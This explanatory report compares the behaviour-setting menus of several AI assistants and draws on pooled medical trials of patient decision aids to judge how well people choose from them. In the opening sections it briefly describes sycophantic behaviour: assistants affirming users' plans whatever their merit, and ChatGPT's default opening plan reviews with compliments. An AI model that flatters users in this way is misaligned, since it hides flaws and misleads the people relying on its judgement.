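# How offering users a menu of AI behaviour trade-offs affects the quality of their choices

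## AI behaviour settings, and how the quality of a choice is measured

Companies that make AI assistants increasingly let users set how warm or blunt the assistant is and how readily it agrees. A *menu* is the set of options offered, which may be presets, levels or a slider. A *setting* is one adjustable feature, such as warmth, that stays the same until the user changes it. The *default* is the option that applies if the user chooses nothing. Few researchers have tested whether people choose well from such menus. Most of the useful evidence comes from trials in medicine, where researchers have worked for decades on the similar problem of helping patients choose between treatments when the best one depends on what the patient wants.

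OpenAI's ChatGPT has one of the longer menus. On its Personalization page, a user picks one of seven options for "base style and tone": Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. The user can also set each of four "characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emoji) to More, Default or Less. Together, these settings allow 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴).

OpenAI describes each style and gives sample answers. In one sample, a user worries because a friend read a message an hour ago and has not replied. In the Default style, ChatGPT first reassures the user that spiralling is normal. In the Efficient style, it says that the user is assuming intent from silence and cannot conclude anything yet. Characteristics such as warmth and enthusiasm allow finer adjustments. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, advice on a job interview opens with "You've got this"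 when warmth is set to More, and with company research when it is set to Less. Turning warmth or enthusiasm down is not meant to change the length or completeness of an answer. Separate experiments have tested whether warmth changes accuracy.

Choosing a style has slightly less effect than its label suggests. The style applies to every chat, including old ones, but not to emails, code or résumés that ChatGPT drafts on request, and a saved memory or written instruction can override it. Someone who once told ChatGPT to be supportive and later picks Candid may get a weaker version of Candid without knowing why.

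### What other products offer

Anthropic has been phasing out the styles menu in its assistant, Claude, which had presets such as Concise, Explanatory and Formal. According to its *Styles are moving to skills*, Anthropic is removing those three presets and, eventually, the whole menu. A fourth preset, Learning, becomes a "skill", an add-on that the user installs and then activates in a conversation. Styles that users wrote themselves also become skills, which stay off until the users find them and turn them on. The simplest replacement is a written instruction describing the tone the user wants, which Claude applies to all conversations.

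Google relies on written instructions as well. In the Gemini app, users type in what they want Gemini to remember. Google's page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* lists no preset tones, and its examples (vegetarian recipes, no car) are more about facts and tastes than manner. Gemini in Google's office programs takes separate instructions, and those from the app do not carry over. One sample instruction in Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* is for a professional but enthusiastic tone. Google extended these instructions to Drive, Sheets and other programs in September 2026 (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). Gemini may also get something closer to a menu. Pal (2026), in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*, reported a test of voice controls for energy, warmth, formality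 and speaking speed.

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa+, has settings more like ChatGPT's. Users can keep the original style or choose Brief, Chill, Sweet or Sassy. Amazon built these four styles from five dimensions, including formality, humour and directness, which ranges from diplomatic to blunt. Users cannot adjust the dimensions individually, so those who want both Sweet's encouragement and Brief's directness have to choose between them. They also have to set the style separately on each device.

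By late 2026 there was no standard menu of AI behaviour settings. ChatGPT and Alexa+ users pick from a list, while Claude and Gemini users mostly have to know what they want and write it down. Writing allows far more options but doesn't show users what they are.

### Settings of format and settings of value

Some of these settings, such as those for emoji, headers and lists, are matters of taste, and a bad choice does little harm. A person who dislikes emoji can set them to Less, see the result in the next answer and change the setting back if it looks wrong.

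Other settings involve a *value trade-off*, where more of one good means less of another. The clearest example is the choice between agreement and challenge. An assistant that supports the user's plan is pleasant and encouraging, but one that looks for flaws is more useful when the plan has them. Another example is the choice between caution and frankness. A cautious assistant sends a worried user to a doctor, while a frank one says what the symptom probably is and accepts some risk of being wrong. In both cases, it is hard for users to see during the conversation what they are giving up. For instance, a user who chose agreement never reads the objections the assistant left out.

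*Sycophantic AI*, which affirms the user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it, is at the far end of the first trade-off. No company offers a preset under that name, but Amazon presents Sweet as the user's "biggest cheerleader". OpenAI recommends Candid for plans and drafts where sugarcoating would get in the way, which suggests that some other styles sugarcoat. Users mostly can't change how cautious ChatGPT is through its menu, since OpenAI states that a personality does not change the safety rules.

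Warmth is harder to classify. If choosing Less warmth doesn't change the content of an answer, the setting belongs in the same category as emoji. But if warmer answers are also softer on the user's mistakes, a person who picks More is making a value trade-off that the menu doesn't show. OpenAI's notes describe what each style is good for but list no drawbacks.

### The case for menus and the case against

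The argument for menus is that people differ. Amazon says that everyone has their own communication style and that a personal assistant should match it. OpenAI's history supports this argument, because each default it chose displeased some users. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, users protested that the new model was less friendly. The later GPT-5.2 was more professional in manner, and users complained about its tone too. OpenAI introduced the warmth and enthusiasm levels on 19 December 2025, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* traces them to the earlier outcry.

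The same person can also want different behaviour at different times. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* liked the new controls but wanted sliders, and different personalities for different chats, because he uses ChatGPT for both data analysis and idle conversation. His experience supports giving users a choice, but not through settings that apply everywhere until someone changes them.

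One objection to menus is that people may not use them. The consumer-technology columnist Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, says that most people have never opened ChatGPT's menu. She gives no figures, and usage data are a better guide than her impression. But if she is even roughly right, the default matters more than everything else on the menu. She thinks this default is flawed because ChatGPT opens with a compliment when asked to judge a plan, which makes people read the rest more kindly than they should. OpenAI describes the default as clear and neutral.

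A second worry is that people who open the menu will choose badly. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that people most need help with choices that are rare and difficult, that bring little prompt feedback, and whose features they cannot easily translate into experience. The choice between an AI that agrees with the user and one that challenges them fits that description fairly well, although it is easy to reverse. Komando, who recommends the blunter settings, warns that readers may mistake a blunt answer for a more accurate one when only the tone has changed.

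Microsoft's handling of Copilot suggests that a company could build a behaviour into the default instead of offering it on a menu. In January 2026 Microsoft gave the assistant a separate mode, Real Talk, that could disagree with users and challenge their ideas. By March it had withdrawn the mode. It told Windows Latest (2026), a news site about its products, that Real Talk had always been an experiment and that the lessons would go into Copilot more broadly. Microsoft did not claim that people had chosen badly. Still, putting some candour into the default reaches users who would never have opened a menu, though it also reaches those who would have declined the option.

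Menus can also affect people who choose nothing from them. ChatGPT also offered a style called Nerdy until March 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's models had begun using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, more with each generation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* lists training for the Nerdy personality as one cause. The habit was fairly harmless, but an option meant for a few users had changed the models that everyone used.

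### Why the evidence comes from medicine

Both sides of this dispute make predictions about what people do with a menu, and medical researchers have tested such predictions many times. Doctors call a decision *preference-sensitive* when it has more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on the person's values. The standard example is surgery for early breast cancer. A surgeon can remove the tumour and keep the breast, usually with radiotherapy afterwards, or remove the whole breast in a mastectomy, which often makes radiotherapy unnecessary. Trials that followed women for twenty years found about the same survival either way. Cancer is somewhat more likely to return in the breast after breast-conserving surgery. A surgeon cannot look up which operation is better, because that depends on how much a particular woman minds losing the breast, having weeks of radiotherapy, or living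 with the chance of a recurrence.

In *shared decision-making*, which developed for such cases, patient and clinician decide together, using the evidence and what the patient values. Its main tool is the *decision aid*, a leaflet, video or website. At a minimum, a decision aid makes clear that there is a decision to make, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which of those matter to her. OpenAI's descriptions of its styles meet only part of this standard, because they set out options and benefits but leave out the harms.

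The largest collection of evidence is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, including ones about heart drugs and joint replacement. Each trial compared a decision aid with *usual care*, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing.

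The analogy has weak points. Nobody can undo a mastectomy, whereas a ChatGPT user can return to Default in seconds. A patient also has to make a decision and has a clinician to talk to, while a user can ignore the menu and usually has no one to advise her if she opens it. Probably the most important difference is that a surgeon can tell a woman how often cancer comes back after each operation, but OpenAI gives users no comparable figure. It doesn't tell them, for example, how often ChatGPT points out a serious flaw in a plan under Friendly and under Candid.

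### What counts as a good choice

The trials measure how a person makes a preference-sensitive choice and whether the choice suits them. Researchers cannot judge the choice by the option alone, because either option may be right.

The *knowledge score* is the simplest measure. Participants take a short test on the options and their consequences, and researchers score it from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of risk perception* is narrower. It measures whether people know how likely an outcome is, which they can badly misjudge even when they know the outcome is possible. Researchers ask for an estimate, for instance of how many women in 100 will have a recurrence, and count it as accurate if it is close enough to the true figure.

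A person makes an *informed values-congruent choice* when she shows adequate knowledge and chooses the option that matches what she says matters most to her. Researchers set different pass marks for knowledge and elicit values in different ways, so the proportion who "chose well" in one trial is not strictly comparable with the proportion in another. No scoring rule removes the further problem that people who have already made up their minds may report values that justify their decision.

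*Decisional conflict* is a questionnaire score of how uncertain, uninformed or unclear about their values people feel when making a choice. In the usual version, they respond to statements such as "I know the benefits of each option" on a five-point scale from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The score is the average answer multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Researchers often report parts of it separately, especially those on feeling informed and being clear about one's values. Some trials also record whether patients took part in the decision or left it to the clinician, and some use a separate questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale, to ask people later how they feel about their choice.

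Ruth and Carol, two invented women, both have early breast cancer and both choose mastectomy. The pass mark on the knowledge test is 60.

| | Ruth | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 (knowledge score) | 9 (90) | 4 (40) |
| Extra survivors she expects from mastectomy, per 100 women | 0: accurate | 20: inaccurate |
| Importance of keeping the breast, 0 to 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Importance of avoiding radiotherapy, 0 to 10 | 9 | 3 |
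| Informed values-congruent choice | Yes | No |
| Answers to three statements about feeling informed | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Decisional conflict, "informed" part | 25 | 8 |

Hospital records would show the same decision for Ruth and Carol. Ruth knows the facts and has chosen the operation that suits her. Carol badly wants to keep her breast and is giving it up for a survival benefit that does not exist. Yet Carol has the better (lower) decisional conflict score. Her average answer is one third, which multiplied by 25 gives about 8, while Ruth scores 25. Carol feels well informed because she does not know what she has missed. Decisional conflict measures a feeling, so a low score is a good sign only alongside a decent knowledge score.

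The same scoring would mostly work for an AI menu. A knowledge test for ChatGPT's styles could cover whether a new style applies to old chats (it does), changes the tone of an email draft (it does not) or changes the safety rules (it does not). Questions about values could cover how much users mind criticism and how much they mind missing out on it. Scoring the accuracy of risk perception would have to wait until somebody measured what each style does. Like the hospital records, counts of how many people pick Candid or Friendly don't show how well each person chose.

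Four statistical terms recur in the trials:

- In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the decision aid and who gets the comparison, so that the two groups differ at the start only by luck.
- A *mean difference* is one group's average score minus the other's: 70 points on a knowledge test with an aid and 60 without gives a mean difference of 10.
- A *risk ratio* is the proportion of people with some outcome in one group divided by the proportion in the other, so 40 in 100 against 20 in 100 gives 2, as does 4 in 100 against 2 in 100.
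- A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around such a result, calculated so that about 95 of every 100 ranges made this way would contain the true value; if it includes 0 for a mean difference, or 1 for a risk ratio, the data are compatible with no effect.

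## What the pooled trials of patient decision aids found

People who use a decision aid learn more about their options than people who get usual care, and they are probably more likely to pick the option that suits them. These are the main results of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the Cochrane review of 209 trials. The reviewers searched for trials up to March 2022, and about half of those included were new since the 2017 edition. Cardiovascular treatments were the most common subject, with 22 trials, while screening for bowel, prostate and breast cancer together accounted for 44. About half of the 209 trials took place in the United States, according to *Decision Aids for Patients Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions* (Sonoda and Uppugunduri, 2024), a summary for family doctors.

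The aids and decisions differed a great deal, so the reviewers used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial and estimates the average effect.

| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Participants | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed values-congruent choice | Risk ratio 1.75 | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | 9,377 | Moderate |
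| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 | 25,492 | High |
| Accurate risk perception | Risk ratio 1.94 | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | 7,796 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 | 12,104 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values (0 to 100) | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 | 11,880 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | Risk ratio 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | 4,348 | High |

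"Certainty" is the reviewers' confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate. The scale has four levels, from very low to high.

The gain in knowledge is equivalent to about one extra correct answer on a ten-question test. Comparison groups in the 2017 edition averaged 57 points out of 100, according to NICE's *Shared decision making* (2020), a draft evidence review by the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. A typical aid would therefore take someone from nearly six right answers to nearly seven. Sonoda and Uppugunduri also report that, with an aid, about 25 more people in every 100 judged the risks accurately and about 7 fewer left the decision to the clinician.

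It is harder to say whether the changes in how people felt are large. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients*, treat 10 points on a 100-point scale as the smallest difference that matters clinically. By that standard, the drop in feeling uninformed is barely large enough to matter, and the drop in feeling unclear about values is too small. The effects look larger when compared with the scores associated with acting on a decision or delaying it. People who score 25 or less on these scales tend to follow through on their decisions, while people who score above 38 tend to put them off, and 10 points is most of the gap between those scores.

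Decision aids added little to consultation time. Consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer when patients used an aid during them (interval 0.79 to 2.20; 8 trials). When patients used one beforehand, consultations were about three minutes shorter on average, but the interval runs from almost eight minutes shorter to almost two minutes longer (5 trials), so there may be no difference. The reviewers found no difference in later regret.

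### The main result in numbers of people

To work out how many people benefit, the risk ratio of 1.75 has to be multiplied by a baseline rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 of every 100 people who get usual care make an informed values-congruent choice. With a decision aid, the number would be 25 × 1.75, or about 44, with a confidence interval of 36 to 53. That is 19 more people, but the other 56 would still choose without knowing enough or against their own values.

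The assumed 25 is close to the figure behind Sonoda and Uppugunduri's estimate of a gain of 18.6 people per 100, or one for every five or six who receive an aid. But the starting point varied widely between trials. In *CHOOSING TREATMENTS CONGRUENT WITH VALUES*, Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2015) found 11 trials with usable figures in an earlier edition of the Cochrane review. In the comparison groups, the proportion who chose in line with their values ranged from 12% to 67%. A ratio of 1.75 cannot apply across that whole range, because it would raise 67% to 117%.

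Across those 11 trials, the average rose from 38.2% without an aid to 49.5% with one, a gain of 11 people per 100. The later and larger set of trials deserves more weight, but the effect is probably best remembered as 11 to 19 extra people in 100, not as a 75% improvement.

### What a participant did

Researchers at Georgetown University in Washington published one of the 209 trials in 2013. According to NICE, it included 543 men aged 40 to 70 who had signed up for prostate cancer screening and had never had the disease. Whether to be screened is a preference-sensitive decision because screening finds some dangerous cancers early but also finds others that would never have caused trouble.

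The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of four groups, which received either the decision aid or a fact sheet, at home or in the clinic. They took baseline measurements before the men read anything. The decision aid described the disease, the options and how likely each outcome was. It also included other people's stories, an exercise on what mattered to the reader and a summary worksheet. The fact sheet was three pages of questions and answers that took about five minutes to read. It covered who should have the test, how to interpret the result and what the test can miss. After two months and again after 13 months, the researchers measured knowledge, decisional conflict and satisfaction with the decision, and recorded whether the men had been screened.

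The researchers did not score whether each man's decision matched his values, even though the aid had asked him to think about them. Most of the other research teams didn't either.

A large German trial, *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* (Reder and Kolip, 2017), made informed choice its main outcome. The researchers sampled 7,400 women aged 50, the age at which Germany first invites women to breast screening. Some received the standard brochure and others a decision aid, and they filled in online questionnaires beforehand, afterwards and three months later. The researchers judged whether each woman's choice was informed from what she knew, what she thought of screening, and whether she intended to go or had gone.

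### Why the most important result rests on 21 trials

Few teams report the outcome, probably partly because it requires all three measurements and a rule for comparing them. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews of such measures and repeatedly found the same imbalance. In one review of 49 decision-aid trials, 36 measured knowledge and only 12 measured congruence, although the usual definitions of a good decision require both.

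The small number of trials is also the reason for the moderate rating. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* explains that only a small share of decision aid trials have results on congruence. If teams measured congruence mainly when they had designed an aid to improve it, the average aid would improve it less than the pooled figure suggests.

The evidence has improved, though. In 2017 the reviewers had 10 trials and a risk ratio of 2.06, which they rated as low certainty because the estimate was imprecise, results varied between trials, and the measures were indirect and had no agreed standard. With 21 trials, the estimate has fallen to 1.75. The lower end of the confidence interval has barely moved (from 1.46 to 1.44), while the upper end has fallen from 2.91 to 2.13. The new trials therefore make a very large effect less likely but don't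 weaken the evidence that there is some effect.

### The dispute over measuring congruence

The most common method is the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which 8 of the 18 trials in Munro and colleagues' analysis used. It reduces each person to three yes-or-no answers: whether she knows enough, has a positive attitude to the option, and takes it. Only two of the eight combinations count as informed. In the survey *Informed Choice in the German Mammography Screening Program*, a woman with sufficient knowledge counted as informed if she liked the idea of screening and intended to go, or disliked it and intended to stay away. A woman who knew the facts and disliked screening but planned to attend counted as uninformed.

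The first difficulty is deciding how much knowledge is enough. *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) cites a study with 13 knowledge questions. Raising the pass mark from 8 correct answers to 13 reduced the proportion of the same participants classed as having made an "informed choice" from 88% to 19%. Some teams set the pass mark at the median score, so about half of participants count as knowledgeable however little the group knows.

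Test design also matters. In the pilot for a Spanish trial, *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, women greatly overestimated how often screening helps and underestimated how often it harms. The researchers then revised the numerical questions, using multiple choice where an earlier study had used open-ended questions.

A randomised trial applies the same pass mark to both groups, so it can still show which group did better, but the size of the effect depends on the pass mark. An increase in the pass rate from 10% to 20% gives a risk ratio of 2, while an increase from 70% to 80% gives 1.14, even though both are 10 extra people in 100. Pooling ratios from trials with different pass marks therefore gives an average that is hard to interpret.

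A more serious problem is that the measure includes knowledge, so an aid can raise the score just by teaching people facts, even if nobody's choice fits their values any better. Suppose that in both groups 80 in 100 people choose in line with their attitudes, regardless of how much they know. If 31% pass the knowledge test with usual care and 55% pass with the aid, informed choices rise from about 25 in 100 to 44 in 100. That is roughly the pooled result, with no improvement in how often choices match attitudes.

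These figures are invented, but some evidence suggests that something like this happens. Munro and colleagues found no significant effect when they pooled the three trials with figures from other methods, though three trials are too few to settle the question. *Web-based decision aids to support breast cancer screening decisions*, a pooled analysis of online aids, found a similar pattern. With the aids, 86% more women made an informed choice, but women's intentions about being screened did not change. Switches in each direction may have cancelled out, but the simpler explanation is that many women kept their original plan and understood it better.

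That would still be useful, since people are better placed when they know what they are giving up. But it is a weaker claim than saying that aids lead people to options that suit them better.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as the choice. According to Sprosen and colleagues, 72% of the trials that Munro's team examined recorded which option people preferred or intended to take, and only 17% recorded what they did. Intentions are easier to collect, but people do not always act on them. Ghanouni and colleagues recommend publishing the answers to each knowledge question and analysing knowledge and attitudes as matters of degree, rather than classing each choice as either informed or not. Their advice would suit a menu of AI styles better than the standard measure, because a person chooses among seven options rather than accepting or declining one.

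### Weak comparisons and missing outcomes

An aid's measured benefit depends partly on what the comparison group received, which was sometimes very little. In a 1996 trial on prostate screening, men in the comparison group heard one sentence about the test. In a 2000 trial on bowel cancer screening, the comparison group received five sentences. In a British trial, women deciding about an abortion received either a decision aid or a leaflet about contraception after an abortion, which would probably not have helped them decide. Even an ordinary information sheet would look good against these comparisons. The Georgetown trial was a fairer test of whether an aid adds anything to plain information, because its comparison group received a three-page fact sheet.

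The reviewers also had trouble judging how well the trials were run. For 161 of the 209, the published reports didn't make clear whether participants and staff knew who was getting the aid. Knowing would probably affect the questionnaires about feelings most, since people who know they have received something special may say they feel better informed. It is less likely to distort a knowledge test. For 100 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers had reported everything they measured, and 34 trials had at least one feature that put them at high risk of bias.

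Timing also makes the aids look better, because the pooled scores mostly come from soon after people used them, when the answers to the knowledge test were fresh in their minds. Later effects are largely unknown. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, points out that no trial measured health outcomes linked to preferences, meaning whether people got the result they had chosen the option for. For a woman like Ruth, who picked mastectomy mainly to avoid radiotherapy, that would mean checking whether she did avoid it. Jordan adds that there is too little evidence on whether people stick with the option they choose, which matters a lot for a drug they have to take for years.

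### Reviews since 2024

Newer reviews mostly support the finding on knowledge but are less encouraging about patients' feelings about their decisions. Chen and colleagues pooled 30 trials with 4,303 cancer patients, found in a search up to November 2025. Knowledge rose by 0.91 standard deviations (0.49 to 1.33), a large effect by the usual conventions. Decisional conflict fell by only 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39), and satisfaction with the decision hardly changed. Chen and colleagues did not pool results on congruence, so the 21 trials in the Cochrane review remain the main evidence for it.

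*Patient decision aids in breast surgery and breast reconstruction reduce decisional conflict* reports weaker results than its title suggests. Across eight studies with 708 patients, decision aids had an advantage over standard care of just 3.08 points out of 100, and the confidence interval (−0.62 to 6.79) includes zero. Only two of the eight studies found a significant improvement.

A trial in thyroid cancer, *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, found no advantage for the aid on its secondary outcomes. Both groups averaged 4.0 on objective knowledge. With groups of 38 and 35 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

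The uneven quality of the aids may explain some of these disappointing results. Lopez-Fernandez, Aguilar Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools*, reviewed 29 studies in breast cancer and found that only half used aids that met the international quality criteria. These criteria include presenting the options fairly and giving the chances of each outcome. Pooling the results of good and poor aids probably understates how well the good ones work.

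### What the trials did not test

All of these aids gave people more than a list, although the help with values could be as slight as describing the outcomes clearly enough for readers to judge which ones mattered to them. The 2017 edition also excluded trials of hypothetical choices, so its evidence comes from patients facing real decisions. It is fairly good evidence that information, together with help in weighing it, improves choices, at least in the sense that more people make informed ones.

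No trial in the review tested a bare list of options, because such a list would not have qualified as a decision aid. ChatGPT's menu of styles leaves out the drawbacks, so it is closer to a bare list than to the decision aids patients received in these trials.

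## Trials that compare one way of presenting options with another

Most of the trials in the Cochrane review compared a decision aid with general information or with nothing, so they don't show which part of the aid helped. Other researchers have compared two aids, or one aid with and without a particular feature. Their results are more useful to a company that has already decided to offer a menu and has to lay it out. Most of the differences were small.

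### Exercises that help people work out what they value

Some decision aids describe the options and also include a *values-clarification exercise*, in which the reader might rate the outcomes, rank them or discuss them with someone. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises.

In the 11 trials with usable figures, people who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to choose an option that clashed with their stated values (interval 2 to 6). This means about one more person would choose in line with their values for every 25 who did an exercise. In 14 trials, decisional conflict fell by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29), which would be 4 points on a 100-point scale if scores had a standard deviation of 20 points.

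Four people in 100 is well below the 11 to 19 in 100 for whole decision aids. But Witteman and colleagues counted only whether people's choices matched their values, while the figure for whole decision aids can also rise when more people pass a knowledge test. Some trials didn't measure knowledge, so Witteman and colleagues could not tell whether people had understood the options when they stated their values.

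The exercises that did best at matching choices to values used *multicriteria decision analysis*. The user rates how much each outcome matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits the ratings. In the simplest version:

fit of an option = sum over all outcomes of (importance of the outcome × how far the option delivers it)

Carol, the invented patient who chose mastectomy by mistake, rated keeping her breast 9 and avoiding radiotherapy 3. Suppose that mastectomy spares 80 in 100 women radiotherapy and breast-conserving surgery spares none. For Carol, breast-conserving surgery then scores 9 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 9, and mastectomy scores 9 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Carol would have seen from these scores that she was about to choose the wrong operation. For Ruth, who rated keeping her breast 2 and avoiding radiotherapy 9, breast-conserving surgery scores 2 and mastectomy scores 7.2.

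Witteman and colleagues also summarise experiments from 2020 in which adults imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Because the decision was the same each time, the exercises can be compared fairly directly.

| Exercise | What the user does | Choices matched values more often? | Decisional conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists or rates the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No | Lower |
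| Rating scales | Rates the importance of each outcome | No | Lower |
| Allocation of points | Divides a fixed budget of points between outcomes | Yes | Lower |
| Decision analysis | Rates outcomes, then sees how well each option fits | Yes | Lower, where measured |

Rating outcomes or listing pros and cons made people feel better about the decision without improving it. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested a different exercise, in which people rate sets of features and each new set depends on their earlier answers. It improved the match between choices and values, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. A company that judged its menu by how confident users felt could easily drop an exercise that improves choices in favour of one that only makes users feel better.

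There are reasons to be cautious about decision analysis. Witteman and colleagues found no significant difference between exercises that showed users the implications of their values and those that did not, or between exercises that made people face trade-offs and those that did not. But in the five studies that compared exercises directly, explicit feedback on fit led to somewhat better outcomes, and participants preferred it.

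The bigger problem is that the test is partly circular, because the model tells Carol which operation matches her ratings and the researchers then check whether she picked it. Someone who always chose the operation the model named would get a perfect score. That is fine if the ratings capture what she wants, but the rating exercise can itself change them. In experiments on prostate screening with about 600 men, slightly fewer men named the risk of dying as what mattered most after making a series of choices between imaginary tests. An exercise based on rating and ranking made the same risk more important. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened.

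The decisions were imaginary in 18 of the 43 trials. The reviewers found no difference between real and imaginary decisions, but they wanted more trials with real ones. Open discussion, which many doctors would consider ideal, did not produce strong results.

### Length and plain language

Adding an exercise to a decision aid makes it longer, and people may not finish a long one. In *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, Fagerlin, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues (2021) compared a simple booklet with a complex one. They randomly assigned one of the two to each of 1,028 men having a prostate biopsy at four US veterans' hospitals. The simple booklet used plain language, gave risks as numbers of people out of 100, included patients' stories and encouraged men to take an active part in the decision. The complex one required a higher reading level, gave side effects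 as percentages and used decision trees to set out the treatments.

The analysis covers the 285 men who turned out to have localised cancer. Men given the simple booklet answered 53% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 48% for men given the complex one, a difference that could be due to chance. The men with the simple booklet spent less time reading, found the booklet more helpful and were more likely to show it to a partner (46% against 30%). Before they saw the urologist, they were also more eager to share in the decision and more likely to be considering watchful waiting, which means leaving the cancer untreated until it causes symptoms.

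Even so, the two groups had received much the same treatments by six months after diagnosis. Recordings of the consultations suggest this was because treatment depended largely on the urologist's recommendation, which depended more on the man's age and tumour grade than on his wishes. In over a third of consultations, the urologist left out surveillance. ChatGPT users can change a setting without an expert overruling them, so presentation could matter more on a menu than it did in these clinics.

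The trial is weak evidence for the effect of any single feature, because the booklets differed in many ways at once. Four of the researchers had also helped develop the simple booklet.

Pickles, Kazda and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating two decision aids for Australian men supporting informed decisions*, tested the effect of length more cleanly. They wrote a ten-page aid on prostate screening, then made a two-page version of it. About 3,000 men aged 45 to 60, recruited through an online survey panel, each read one version.

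Slightly more men made an informed choice after reading the longer aid (38%) than after reading the short one (33%), a difference of about 5 points (interval 1 to 8). The extra pages helped most with *overdiagnosis*, which is when screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Of the men with the long aid, 34% could pick out the right description of the term, compared with 24% of those with the short one. But more men with the short aid knew roughly how common overdiagnosis is (33% chose the correct number, compared with 29% with the long one). More men thought the long aid was too long (39%, compared with 25% for the short one).

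As in other trials of informed choice, the result depends on what counts as a pass. When the researchers counted only the questions about concepts, not those about numbers, 46% of the long-aid group and 43% of the short-aid group made an informed choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A five-point gain is still worth having for a decision about cancer, but it would not justify eight extra pages for a choice of chatbot style.

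### A short exercise against hours of information

A brief aid can also leave out most of the information and focus on the user's preferences. *Preference Elicitation and Treatment Decision-Making Among Men Diagnosed With Prostate Cancer* (Diefenbach, Marziliano and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of one such program, Healium, which takes 10 to 13 minutes. A man with localised prostate cancer first says whether he wants treatment now or would rather wait. He then moves sliders to show how much various side effects or features of that choice would bother him, and a coloured circle grows as he does so. If he would be very bothered by something his choice is likely to involve, Healium shows him the mismatch and prompts him to revise his ratings or explore another treatment.

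The comparison group used Healing Choices, an older program from the same team with several hours of text and video. Among the 327 men in the trial, decisional conflict fell in both groups over six weeks, from 35 to 7 with Healium and from 32 to 6 with Healing Choices. The team concluded that the brief program worked as well as the long one. That may be right, but the trial had no group without an aid, and many of the men would have decided by then and felt less torn anyway.

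Of the 105 men who used Healium and whose treatment decision was known and fell into the main categories, 27 chose active surveillance (regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer progresses), compared with 11 of 91 in the other group. A smaller share of Healium users chose surgery (30 of 105, compared with 41 of 91). The researchers suggest that people who weigh the pros and cons more deeply prefer less aggressive treatment. Another possible reason is that Healium's opening question compares waiting with all the active treatments together, while an ordinary list would present waiting as one of three options.

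Diefenbach and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions matched the men's values, so we cannot tell which group chose better. Their trial does suggest that a ten-minute program can change what people choose, and a designer who can do that needs a way to check that the change is an improvement.

### Asking people to think harder

*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (Rubin, Buehler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more thought leads to better choices. If it does, a menu could tell users to take their time. The 199 participants were hospital patients aged 60 or over with serious cancer, heart disease or lung disease. They said which treatments they would accept if they became much more ill. Half had to answer at once, on instinct, while remembering a five-digit number, which limited their ability to reason. The other half had to wait at least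 a minute before answering and then explain their decision.

| Would accept | Answered on instinct | Answered after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding tube | 42% | 44% |
| Antibiotics for a serious infection | 39% | 43% |
| Breathing tube | 59% | 60% |
| Tracheostomy (asked only of those who accepted a breathing tube) | 37% | 41% |

The researchers also calculated that, for these four treatments, the data were about four to six times as likely if the instructions made no difference as if they did.

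Reflection did not bring patients' choices closer to their values either. Among the 46 patients who had said that needing constant care would be as bad as death or worse, 10% of the instinctive group and 32% of the reflective group accepted a tracheostomy that would leave them needing such care. With so few patients, the gap could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if reflection helped.

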